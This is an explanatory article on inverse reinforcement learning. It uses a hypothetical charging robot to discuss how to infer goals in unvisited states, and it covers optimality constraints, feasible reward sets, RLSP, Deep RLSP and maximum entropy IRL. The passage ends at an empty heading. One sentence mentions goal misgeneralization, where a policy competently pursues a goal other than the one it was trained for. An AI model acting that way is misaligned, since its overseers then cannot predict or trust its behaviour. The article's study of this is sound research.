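# Weighting unvisited states by a policy's preferences when inferring its goals

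## What does it mean to infer a goal beyond the recorded states?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goal from a record of its behavior. The record covers only some situations, but a claim about the goal normally has to hold in the others too. One way to account for unrecorded situations is to include them in the inference, weighting each one more heavily the more the agent would prefer to reach it.

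In a hypothetical example, engineers film a household robot in ten rooms of a building. In every room, the robot rolls to the charging dock, which happens to be under the window, and stays there. An eleventh room was locked during filming. Its dock is in a dark corner, and its window is on the opposite wall. "The robot seeks the dock" and "the robot seeks bright light" fit the ten recordings equally well but predict different behavior in the eleventh room.

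### States, rewards and values

A state is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. In this example, it consists of the room, the floor tile the robot stands on, its battery charge and which doors are open. In each state the robot takes an action, such as moving one tile north, and a transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each possible next state. The policy π gives the probability that the robot takes each action in each state. Running the policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, and the ten recordings form the trajectory dataset D. An unvisited state is one that does not occur in D.

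A reward function R assigns a number to what a state gives by itself. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general form in which the reward also depends on the action and on the next state, but for the robot one number per state is enough. If its goal is to be at the dock, then R is 1 on the dock's tile and 0 everywhere else. Value is a different quantity, the expected sum of rewards from a state onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

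V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

With γ = 0.9, a robot that sits on the dock forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A tile three steps away has a reward of 0, but its value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 for a robot that drives straight to the dock.

The visitation distribution describes how often a policy is in each state when it runs from given starting states. In the discounted version, a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. Skalse and Abate show that a policy's expected total reward is then the sum over states of visits times reward. A state without visits adds nothing to this sum, so a policy can earn the highest possible total even if it would take bad actions in states it never enters. Ten flawless recordings are therefore compatible with any behaviour in the locked room.

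### What IRL infers, and what it has to assume

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that does well by it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an observed policy and tries to recover a reward function as close as possible to the unknown one behind it. The obvious alternative is behavioural cloning, which only fits a model that predicts the agent's action from the state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts the two using an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. Cloning mimics the expert's actions, whereas IRL looks for the features of the routes that best explain those actions. Parr's course slides, *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), list the small number of training states as a main weakness of cloning, one that gets worse when the environment changes.

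A clone of the robot has no recorded action to copy in the eleventh room. An inferred reward still yields a prediction there, because one can compute which behaviour would earn the most reward. Ng and Russell, who gave IRL its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), valued the reward function for this reason. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes them calling it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

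In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) say only that a reward can carry over to unseen dynamics "in principle". Skalse and Abate prove that this is not guaranteed. If the transition function changes in even one state, two reward functions that fit the observed policy equally well can be as far apart under the new dynamics as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. The two papers are compatible, since Villin and colleagues rely on demonstrations under several different dynamics, and the earlier results they build on need at least two that differ enough. For the robot, one more recording in a room where the dock and window are apart would probably help more than ten more like the first.

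Behaviour implies nothing about reward until someone assumes how the agent turns reward into action. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, list the assumptions in use. Ng and Russell took the observed policy to be optimal. Others allow it to fall short of the optimum by up to a fixed amount. A popular third option is Boltzmann rationality, under which every action has some chance and better actions have more:

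π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summing over all actions a′.

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and β sets how strongly the agent favours the better action. If the robot is three tiles from the dock and can move only toward it or away from it, the step toward the dock has a Q of 7.29 and the step away has 5.90. The robot moves toward the dock about 80% of the time with β = 1 and about 98% of the time with β = 3. A single recorded step away from the dock therefore rules out the dock goal if the robot is perfectly optimal, but a Boltzmann-rational robot with that goal and β = 1 would take that step about one time in five.

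The other common model, maximum causal entropy, describes an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Skalse and Abate motivate it with a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several changes, because one missed connection would ruin the faster route. Lazzati and colleagues point out that researchers who start from different models are looking for different reward functions, even when they observe the same policy. Even under a single model, more than one reward function fits the policy. The Gradient notes that every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, so a zero reward always fits.

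### Three kinds of unvisited state

The recordings can miss a state for quite different reasons.

The robot could have reached some states that it never visited. Suppose each of the ten rooms had a rug in the middle, and the robot could have parked on it but never did. Given a rationality model, this is evidence that the robot preferred spending that time at the dock. The evidence is only about how the two compare, since the robot may like rugs but like docks more.

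Other states, such as the locked room, could not be reached from the recorded starting points whatever the robot did. Villin and colleagues define a state as unreachable at a given step if no policy enters it at that step with positive probability. They fix the policy's action there by convention, for instance as a uniform random choice, because it affects neither the trajectories nor the values. They also show that no number of demonstrations under the same dynamics can determine the reward in such a state. Skalse and Abate go further and assume that every state is reachable, remarking that any others can be removed from the model. Removing them does not affect an evaluation of how well a policy performs in its current environment, but it does not help predict what the robot would do once somebody unlocks the door.

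Out-of-distribution states are unlike the states on which the policy, or a model used to analyse it, was trained, whether or not the robot can reach them. A flooded room with a floating dock would qualify, even though the robot might well be able to drive in. The eleventh room might not qualify. If the manufacturer trained the robot in thousands of simulated rooms, many of them with docks in dark corners, then the room resembles the policy's training data and is missing only from the engineers' footage.

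The same room can still be new to a reward model the engineers fitted to the ten recordings. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn rewards from human input, addresses this second problem and warns that a learned reward may assign arbitrary or misleading values to states the training data did not cover. The robot could then behave sensibly while the engineers' account of it is wrong. The reverse can also happen, when the policy itself acts oddly in strange surroundings or competently pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. Researchers call the latter goal misgeneralization.

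The difference matters because the basis for a claim about the robot's goal changes from case to case. For the rug, the claim is based on choices the robot made. The recordings contain no choices about the locked room, so a claim there depends on a reward function fitted elsewhere and on the assumption that the robot will keep pursuing it. For the flooded room, even a good record of choices may be a poor guide, since whatever produced those choices may not work the same way there. A state can belong to two of these groups, as a locked and flooded room would.

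### Recorded data and queryable policies

How much an investigator has to assume also depends on what they have access to. If they have only recorded data, they don't know what the robot would do in the eleventh room, and more footage of the same kind won't show them. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) makes this point formally: even infinitely many samples never include a state and action that the recording policy has no chance of producing. To fill the gap, the investigator picks a candidate goal g (a reward function proposed as the agent's goal), assumes a rationality model, and computes the policy π_g that follows from the two. The robot's action in the eleventh room is then predicted from these assumptions rather than observed.

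The same paper also shows a limit on what can be inferred from recordings of the agent alone. Suppose the agent always takes the same action in the same state, and nobody knows where its other actions would have led. Then the only reward functions certain to fit are those that give the recorded action at least as much immediate reward as every alternative. This excludes the true reward function of a robot that crosses a cold patch of floor to reach its dock, if standing still would have given it more immediate reward. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that IRL on such data comes close to behavioural cloning and shares its limits. Additional recordings from a second, more exploratory policy ease the problem because they show where the other actions lead.

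A queryable policy is one that the investigator can run in any state they choose. The theoretical literature calls this access to a generative model, which the 2025 paper by Lazzati and colleagues defines as an oracle that takes any state and returns an action sampled from the policy. For the robot, it means placing it on a tile in the eleventh room, or loading a copy of its software into a simulator, and watching what it does. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms need the entire policy, while the third needs only a finite set of trajectories, which they regarded as the more realistic case. Queries are often impractical or dangerous when the agent is a real helicopter or a person driving a car, but they are much easier when the policy is software that the investigator can copy.

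Villin and colleagues study a middle case, in which an investigator cannot place the agent in an arbitrary state but can change its surroundings and then ask for a new demonstration. Their example is a robotics laboratory that varies the placement, mass or friction of the objects a robot handles. Unlocking the eleventh room is also a change of this kind, and it lets the robot choose whether to enter a state it could not reach before.

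Querying replaces an assumption about the robot's action with an observation, but it does not reveal the goal behind that action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recall that, in general, the reward cannot be identified even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. A robot seen driving into the dark corner of the eleventh room is probably not seeking light, but it may be seeking either the dock or the corner itself.

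### Counting states by preference

Any test of a candidate goal over unvisited states has to settle how much each state counts. It can give more weight to the states the policy would more strongly prefer to reach. A candidate goal then loses more credit for mispredicting the robot's behaviour in a state the robot would go out of its way to reach than on a tile it would never cross. Counting all states equally is the simplest choice but not a good one. If the eleventh room has 400 floor tiles, the dock's tile and the window's tile together make up only 0.5% of the total, although a robot with either candidate goal would spend nearly all its time on one of them. Weighting unvisited states by the policy's preferences has no settled name, and its components come from separate lines of work.

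The reason to weight unvisited states by a policy's preferences comes from what it means to have a goal. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes an agent as goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve its goal. If that is right, a capable agent will steer toward the states it prefers as soon as it can, so errors about those states will lead us to mispredict where it ends up. The argument is weaker for states that will stay out of reach, since what the robot would do in the eleventh room matters little if nobody ever opens it.

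Evidence tends to be thinnest for unvisited states, which makes weighting them by the policy's preferences risky. A state can look attractive because the agent would prefer it, or because the estimate is wrong and there is no recording to correct it. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), which proposes a cautious way of learning rewards from fixed datasets, reports that existing IRL algorithms often overestimate the reward of actions absent from the data. Weights based on such estimates would favor states whose rewards are overestimated.

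"Prefer" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an agent with the candidate goal would visit a state often. Computing this requires the candidate goal, a rationality model, the dynamics and a set of starting states, and it gives a high score to places the agent merely passes through. For example, a corridor that leads to every dock in the building gets many visits even though the agent gains nothing by being there.

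It can also refer to the states that have high value under the candidate goal. Every state has a value, even if the agent can't reach it, so we can use this reading to rank states inside a locked room. But like counting visits, it assumes the candidate goal is correct, so a wrong candidate produces wrong weights.

The remaining reading is that a policy prefers the states it picks when offered a choice. The investigator places the robot at a fork between two rooms and records which way it goes. This measures the policy itself rather than a hypothesis about it, but the investigator must be able to query the policy and can't test every pair of states.

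The readings can lead to different results even in a single building. Suppose the candidate goal is to charge as fast as possible, and a locked room holds a charger that works twice as fast as the docks. Sitting at the fast charger has a value of 20, compared with 10 for an ordinary dock. The expected number of visits to the fast charger is zero while the door stays locked. If an engineer opens the door and offers the robot both, a robot that has never come across a fast charger may still drive to the dock it knows.

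## What does recorded behaviour imply about states the agent did not visit?

When an agent takes one option, it turns down others, so a recording of its behaviour contains some evidence about states it never visited. IRL uses this evidence by assuming that the agent is optimal, which implies that the option it took was worth at least as much as any it turned down.

### The optimality inequality

Suppose the robot takes action a* in state s. If it is optimal, then for every other action a that it could have taken,

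Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a).

Each Q is the reward of the present state plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture on Ng and Russell's paper, writes both sides out:

R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, V(s′) is the value of s′ for an agent that continues optimally, and the sums run over all states s′. R(s) and γ appear on both sides and cancel:

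Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The recorded action must therefore lead to states worth at least as much, on average, as the states any other action leads to. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell used this condition to characterise all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. For a fixed policy, values are weighted sums of rewards, so each comparison is a linear constraint on the rewards. A linear program can then search for reward functions that satisfy all the constraints.

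A state that the robot passed up appears on the right-hand side, so the inequality puts an upper limit on its value but not on its reward. Suppose the robot turns towards a dock worth 10 and away from a tile with a reward of 50. After one step on that tile, it would get stuck and lose 5 per step forever. The tile's value is 50 − 0.9 × 50 = 5, so an optimal robot avoids it even though its reward is fifty times what the dock gives per step. The limit on value restricts the reward more tightly if the robot could have stayed. A rug it could park on forever is worth at least ten times its reward per step, so if the robot passed it up for the dock, that reward can be at most 1, the same as the dock's.

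The recorded behaviour sets no lower limit on the rug's reward, so the reward may also be very negative. Avoiding something is evidence of dislike only if the agent gives up other reward to avoid it. Suppose the direct route to the dock takes three steps and crosses a rug on the first, but the robot goes around it in five. The detour is worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90, while the direct route is worth 7.29 plus 0.9 times the rug's reward. An optimal robot takes the detour only if the rug's reward is about −1.54 or lower.

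The inequality places no limit on the reward of a tile in the locked eleventh room, because no action leads there and that reward contributes nothing to either side.

### How the evidence weakens with distance

The limit on a passed-up option gets looser the longer the option takes to pay off. Imagine the robot at a fork, with γ = 0.9. It turns right, into a state worth 10. The left branch gives nothing for k further steps and then a payoff of X. From the first state on the left, that payoff is worth 0.9ᵏX, so turning right implies 0.9ᵏX ≤ 10, or

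X ≤ 10 / 0.9ᵏ.

With k = 0, the payoff can be at most 10. It could be as high as about 16.9 at k = 5, and about 82 at k = 20, without the robot ever turning left. If the payoff comes from reaching a place where the robot could stay, 82 corresponds to a reward of 8.2 per step, compared with 1 at the dock.

A candidate goal that puts a payoff of 80 at the end of the twenty-step corridor fits the recorded choice as well as the plain dock goal does. If a method that weights unvisited states by preference takes its weights from the values under that candidate, it gives the end of the corridor far more weight than the dock, although nobody has seen the robot go near the end of the corridor.

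The discount factor is an assumption. If it were 0.99 and the chosen state were still worth 10, the limit at k = 20 would be about 12 instead of 82. An investigator who overestimates the robot's patience will therefore rule out goals it might well have.

Other recorded states can tighten the limit. Suppose the robot once stood three tiles from the dock, where going to the dock was worth 7.29, and only two tiles from some other object. It still went to the dock, so 0.81 times the object's value is at most 7.29, and the object is worth at most 9. We learn much more about an object's value when the robot ignores it from close by than from across the building. Chance loosens the limit. If a turn leads to the object only one time in twenty, and otherwise to somewhere worth nothing, the limit rises from 10 to 200.

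Allowing for mistakes also loosens the limit, most of all for distant payoffs. If the chosen branch may be worth up to 1 less than the alternative, the limit rises by 1.7 for a payoff five steps away and by 8.2 for one twenty steps away. The inequality also assumes that the robot knows what lies at the end of the corridor. If it doesn't, its right turn reflects what it expected to find there, which may have little to do with how much it would like what is actually there.

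### The feasible reward set

Each choice in a recording adds inequalities that the reward function must satisfy. The reward functions that satisfy all of them, including the zero reward, make up the feasible reward set.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) characterises the set exactly. A reward function is feasible if no untaken action would have been better than the actions the policy takes. When the reward may depend on the action as well as the state, every feasible reward has the following form, written here with discounting:

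r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a).

A(s, a) is zero for the actions the policy takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. V can take any value at each state, visited or not, and the formula will give a reward function that makes the policy optimal.

With that freedom, the first state on the left in the fork example could be worth 1,000, provided that turning left is itself worth −891 or less. The inequality still limits the total worth of the turn and everything after it, but not the worth of the state on its own. Conclusions about passed-up states are therefore stronger when the investigator has reason to think that the agent cares about where it ends up and not about how it gets there.

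The formula also requires the policy's action in every state, which a recording doesn't provide. According to Lazzati and colleagues (2024), the definition that Metelli and colleagues introduced in 2021 has the same problem, because it requires the observed policy to be optimal even in states it never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues instead require only that the policy earn the highest possible expected total reward from its actual starting states. They prove that, under this requirement, the agent's actions in states it doesn't visit don't affect whether a reward is feasible.

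That is enough to train a second robot to do as well as the first, but the new definition allows reward functions that imply different things about what the first robot would do in the eleventh room.

### When the data also leave out the dynamics

So far we have assumed that the investigator knows where untaken actions lead, but recordings often don't show this. Lazzati and colleagues add trajectories from a second, more exploratory policy, but some state-action pairs may still be untried. Many dynamics then fit the data but differ on those pairs, and a reward function can be feasible under some of these dynamics but not others.

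Lazzati and colleagues address this by bracketing the true feasible set between two others. The inner set contains the rewards that make the agent optimal under all the dynamics that agree with the data, and the outer set contains those that make it optimal under at least one of them. They prove that no tighter pair can be learned from the same two policies.

Suppose the building has a fast charger somewhere and a side corridor that the robot never enters in the recordings. The candidate goal gives a reward of 1 per step at the dock and 2 per step at the fast charger. If the corridor leads straight to the charger, an optimal robot with this goal would have gone down it, but if it leads to a broom cupboard, the recordings are consistent with the goal. The candidate is therefore in the outer set but not in the inner one.

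The inner set can be so strict that, with recordings of the robot alone, even the plain dock goal fails to qualify. The robot drove straight to the dock from three tiles away and never tried turning left. The data do not rule out that turning left might have put it on the dock immediately, which would make its actual route too slow. This is implausible in a real room, but the definition admits any dynamics that the data do not contradict. This is why IRL on recordings of the agent alone comes so close to behavioural cloning. One recording of a left turn that moves the robot a single tile to the left is enough to rule out this particular shortcut.

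A very high reward in an unvisited state can exclude a candidate from the inner set, because some admissible dynamics place that state one step from the robot's route. It does not exclude the candidate from the outer set, because other admissible dynamics make the state impossible to reach. A candidate that assigns very high reward to a place the agent has never seen will therefore often be in the outer set but not the inner one, which means the data neither support it nor rule it out. The two sets are guaranteed to be the same only if the second policy covers every state and action.

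The guarantees hold for a finite number of states and actions, trajectories of fixed length H, and an agent that always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. Lazzati and colleagues also assume that the second policy has some chance of taking the agent's action in every state the agent reaches, though they say this mainly simplifies the analysis. Their first algorithm, IRLO, computes both sets from estimated dynamics, and with limited data it can wrongly include or exclude a reward. The second, PIRLO, allows for estimation error. With high probability, its inner set contains only feasible rewards and its outer set contains all of them, but this guarantee requires more data. One term in the bound on the number of trajectories grows with H⁶, so doubling H multiplies that term by 64.

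PIRLO sorts candidate rewards into those that fit the data, those that don't, and those that can't be classified from the data. It has been proposed as a way to check the output of other IRL algorithms, and this use has been tried on highway driving data.

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a reward that narrowly misses the feasible set from one that misses it by a lot. In their 2025 paper, Lazzati and colleagues instead score a reward by how far the observed policy's total falls short of the best possible total under that reward. A score of zero means the reward is feasible. In the fork example, a payoff of 90 at twenty steps exceeds the limit of 82, but it is worth only 10.9 from the first state on the left, so the robot gave up only about 0.9 by turning right. An investigator who doubts that the robot is optimal would probably want to keep that candidate.

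The score does not distinguish between candidate rewards that differ in how they value the actions the agent rejected. In one example, an agent always takes the same one of three actions. One candidate reward makes the second action best by 0.01, and another makes the third best by 0.01. Both score 0.01, which Lazzati and colleagues consider correct because the demonstrations give no information about how the two rejected actions compare. For data with gaps, they again calculate a best and a worst case.

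### Adding other demonstrators

One way to learn more about unvisited states is to record more agents that pursue the same goal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study demonstrators who all fall short of the optimum. Each has a declared upper limit on its shortfall, and a reward is feasible if no demonstrator exceeds its limit under that reward. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of feasible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set strictly shrinks when the new demonstrator spends enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier one visited and its declared limit is small enough. If the earlier demonstrators visited n pairs, and the new one spends a discounted share α of its time on other pairs, a limit below α/n is sufficient. This assumes that the rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 over all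 pairs.

The α/n comes from a reward that gives 1/n to each pair already visited and nothing to the rest. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so their data can't exclude it. The newcomer collects only (1 − α)/n, which is α/n less than they do. If the declared limit on its shortfall is smaller than α/n, its data exclude this reward, and we can reject the idea that everything the earlier demonstrators left unvisited is worthless.

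Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with twenty portals that act as shortcuts. In the harder experiment, each demonstrator knew about only one portal and walked past the other nineteen. Someone who assumed these demonstrators were optimal would wrongly conclude that the ignored portals were useless. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to twenty, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A baseline that fits rewards by likelihood barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. The method requires information about how suboptimal each demonstrator may be, which the researchers acknowledge is often unavailable.

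Many candidate rewards usually remain. One method Kim and colleagues propose for choosing among them is to penalise rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal. This is a reasonable way to pick a single reward, but it adds a bias against unvisited states that does not come from the demonstrators' behaviour. Weights based on the resulting reward would have the same bias.

### Preferences left in the state of the world

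An observer can sometimes infer preferences without any recorded actions. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from a single state that somebody has left behind. In its example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact, although she has been walking around the room for some time. The robot can infer that she probably cares about the vase, since otherwise she might well have knocked it over by now. The room with a broken vase is an unvisited state, and the robot learns about it from the fact that Alice avoided it.

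The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), looks for the reward function that makes the observed state most probable. It adds up the probabilities of all the action sequences that could have led Alice to this state, assuming that she follows the maximum causal entropy model, and then adjusts the reward to raise the total. The reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as the number of broken vases. These features extend the inference to unvisited states. Once the algorithm has found a negative weight for broken vases, every state with a broken vase gets a lower reward, including states Alice never visited.

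An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it if she has had more chances to break it. Suppose that, each time she crosses the room, she breaks the vase with probability one half if she doesn't care about it and never breaks it if she does. After one crossing, the vase is twice as likely to be intact if she cares as if she doesn't. After ten crossings, it is 1,024 times as likely. If her route never goes near the vase, it stays intact either way and provides no evidence about whether she cares.

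Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small gridworlds, one of which had two versions. They compared it with a robot that followed only the specified reward and with two methods for avoiding side effects. One penalises any deviation from the features of the initial state. The other, relative reachability, penalises making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

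| Environment | Specified reward only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apple collection | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, full task specified | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Batteries, part of task specified | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
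| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the toy train environment, a train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty immediately breaks the train to keep its position from changing. RLSP gives the train's position no weight, since the train moves whatever Alice does. In the apple environment, the specified reward is zero, but the basket was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket, so the robot harvests more.

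An inferred reward can be wrong without causing trouble. In the battery example, one of two batteries is missing and the train is running. RLSP infers both that Alice wants the train to run and that she dislikes batteries, because either preference would have left almost the same scene. The robot still acts correctly here, but it might not in a building where spare batteries were useful.

RLSP's failure with the distant vase follows from the same logic as its successes. Alice started in a corner, and no sensible route to her goal passed the vase, so the algorithm gives broken vases a weight near zero and the robot walks through the vase. When RLSP is run on the assumption that Alice could have started anywhere, the robot avoids it. Some of those starting points would have given her a shortcut through the vase, and the intact vase suggests that she didn't take it. The outcome is better, but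 the inference now relies on walks that Alice never took, since the vase actually survived because she was never near it.

### What the inference assumes about dynamics and time

RLSP needs a model of the room's dynamics. Without one, it couldn't separate what Alice caused from what would have happened anyway, and the train's position would seem as deliberate as the apples in the basket. Shah and colleagues also point out that some preferences don't show in what people do. We want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but we didn't put it there, so RLSP would not infer this preference.

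The algorithm must also assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, almost any goal could explain her few actions, and the inferred reward is uncertain. If it assumes too long a time, the effect depends on the preference. A vase that is assumed to have survived 100 steps is even stronger evidence that she wants it intact, so conclusions about what to avoid remain accurate. But two apples in 100 steps suggest that she hardly cares about apples, because she could have picked many more. In the batteries environment, the scene after 100 steps can be explained only if Alice waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, and no plausible goal explains that delay well.

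This is another form of the fork problem. How much we can infer from an agent not doing something depends on how easily and how often it could have done it, and here the algorithm relies on assumptions for both.

### Simulating the past in larger environments

RLSP goes through all possible pasts, which is feasible only in very small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduces Deep RLSP, which samples pasts instead. It trains one model to predict which action came just before a given state and another to predict the state before that. With these models, it simulates backwards from the observed state to a possible earlier state. It then simulates forwards from there, using the policy implied by the current reward estimate, and compares the features of the two trajectories. If the current estimate rewards breaking the vase, the vase breaks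 in the forward run but not in the backward run, so the algorithm lowers the reward for broken vases.

Deep RLSP learns its features from other data, such as random movements in the simulator, and keeps the reward a weighted sum of them. Lindner and colleagues explain that a neural network that learned its own features from a single state would probably learn a degenerate reward, such as one that only picks out the observed state. Such a reward would fit perfectly but provide no useful information about any other state. How Deep RLSP judges unvisited states therefore depends heavily on which of them have similar learned features.

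The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine. They trained a policy on the true reward, gave Deep RLSP between 1 and 50 states from that policy's runs, and measured how much true reward the resulting policy earned. The comparisons included GAIL, an imitation method that also received the actions, and AverageFeatures, which ignored the past and rewarded states that resembled the observed ones.

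On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running body, Deep RLSP scored 4,591 from a single state of forward running, compared with 13,236 for the original policy, 6,466 for AverageFeatures and −288 for GAIL. AverageFeatures also beat Deep RLSP on backward running, by 12,443 to 5,730. A state includes the speed of the joints, so a single state of a running cheetah shows most of the task, and simulating the past adds little. Deep RLSP beat AverageFeatures at balancing a pendulum, by 303 to 6, but GAIL reached the maximum of 1,000.

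Simulating the past helped most with skills that have no simple reward. Given one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and move slowly forward, although it sometimes fell over. AverageFeatures produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder. Deep RLSP came close to the original jump only when given 50 states, perhaps because a single frame of a cheetah in mid-air could come from many kinds of jump. Lindner and colleagues judged these results from videos because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

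Deep RLSP needs a simulator, but not a table of transition probabilities. It also discards information about where the agent started, which was decisive in Shah and colleagues' distant vase example. In the skill experiments it simulated at most ten steps into the past, because errors in the backward models accumulate over longer simulations. Ten steps may be enough to work out how a cheetah got onto one leg, but they are less suited to the intact vase, where the evidence comes from how long Alice has had the chance to break it.

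## How do existing IRL algorithms weight unvisited states?

Most IRL algorithms return a single reward function instead of the whole feasible set, so they also assign rewards to states that don't appear in the recordings. One of the most popular methods, maximum entropy IRL, already weights those states by preference, but it uses the preferences of an imagined agent that pursues the candidate goal, not those of the observed agent. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to predict taxi drivers' routes, and the 2026 textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still presents it in much the same form.

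### Recorded visits minus expected visits

Maximum entropy IRL starts from a model of how likely each trajectory τ would be if the agent had the candidate goal g. When actions have predictable results, the model is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z.

R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories the agent could have taken. Trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Many distributions over trajectories match the average features of the recordings. Ziebart and colleagues chose this one because it has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

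The algorithm then adjusts the rewards to make the recordings more probable. Taking logarithms gives log P(τ) = R(τ) − log Z. Suppose we raise the reward of one state s slightly. R(τ) rises in proportion to the number of times the recorded trajectory visits s. Log Z rises in proportion to the average number of visits to s over all possible trajectories, each counted by its probability under the model. The gradient is the difference:

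∂ log P(τ) / ∂R(s) = N(s) − D_g(s).

N(s) is the number of recorded visits to state s, and D_g(s) is the number expected from π_g, a near-optimal policy for the candidate goal g. In an unvisited state, N(s) is zero, so N(s) − D_g(s) equals −D_g(s). The algorithm therefore lowers that state's reward in proportion to how often π_g would visit it.

### An open room and a locked room

In a hypothetical building with three rooms, A, B and C, the robot starts in the hallway and ends each run in one room. All ten recorded runs end in A. The door to B was open and the door to C was locked. If each room has its own reward, the model expects the robot to choose B with probability exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))). Summed over the ten runs, the gradients are:

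| Candidate's rewards | Expected runs to B | Gradient on A | Gradient on B | Gradient on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 5 | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 2 | 8.8 | +8.8 | −8.8 | 0 |
| A = 2, B = 0 | 1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |

Ziebart and colleagues average over the runs, which divides these numbers by ten but changes nothing else.

A candidate that favours B gets the largest correction, because its agent would have gone to B nearly nine times out of ten. Once the candidate favours A, the correction to B becomes small. C's gradient would be 0 even if its reward were 1,000, because none of the possible trajectories ends there.

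The correction to B never reaches zero. With a gap of 5 between the two rewards it is still about −0.07, so the algorithm would keep widening the gap forever. In practice, researchers prevent this by adding a penalty on large rewards. If the penalty is 1 for each unit of reward, positive or negative, the algorithm stops at a gap of about 2.2, where one run in ten is predicted to go to B. The penalty also sets C's reward to exactly 0, while A's ends up at 0 or above and B's at 0 or below. C's rank therefore comes entirely from the penalty, but anyone who reads the rewards as a ranking will conclude that the robot likes C at least as much as B.

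C's reward can also change when C shares a feature with another room, because Ziebart and colleagues, like RLSP, define reward as a weighted sum of features. If carpet is the only feature, and B and C have carpets but A doesn't, the gradient of −5 applies to the weight on carpet. C's reward therefore falls along with B's, even though C has no expected visits.

### Why the candidate's preferences matter

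The observed policy affects the gradient only through the recorded visits, and an unvisited state has none, so the weight on room B depends on the candidate. Weighting rooms by the observed robot's preferences instead would probably give B little weight, since the robot turned it down ten times.

Weighting states by a candidate goal's preferences makes sense for rejecting candidates. If an agent with that goal would spend most of its time in B, the recordings contradict the candidate. But we can't use this weighting to learn what to expect in C, where the weight is always zero.

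The method also treats a state's absence from the data as evidence that the state is worth less. The optimality inequality only implies that B is worth no more than A, whereas the gradient pushes B's value below A's even when the candidate assigns them equal value. This inference is reasonable if the model is right, because an indifferent robot would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing A ten times in a row.

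The inference is much weaker when there are many states and few recordings. Suppose the building has 100 open rooms that the robot likes equally, and its ten runs end in ten different rooms. Starting from equal rewards, the gradient is +0.9 on each visited room and −0.1 on each of the other 90. The algorithm begins to infer that the robot dislikes 90 rooms it just hasn't visited yet. More recordings would correct this mistake, but they wouldn't help if the investigator had the wrong floor plan. If B was locked during filming but the model lists it as open, the −5 is an error, and it grows to −50 with 100 runs.

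The weights also depend on the rationality model. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two places. One route branches off at the first junction, and the other two share a road before they separate. Their maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model, which compares actions one junction at a time, gives the first route 50% and the others 25% each, solely because of where the routes branch. If all ten recorded trips follow one of the routes that share a road, the expected number of trips on the unvisited first route is five under the Boltzmann model and 3.3 under maximum entropy.

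### Calculating expected visits exactly

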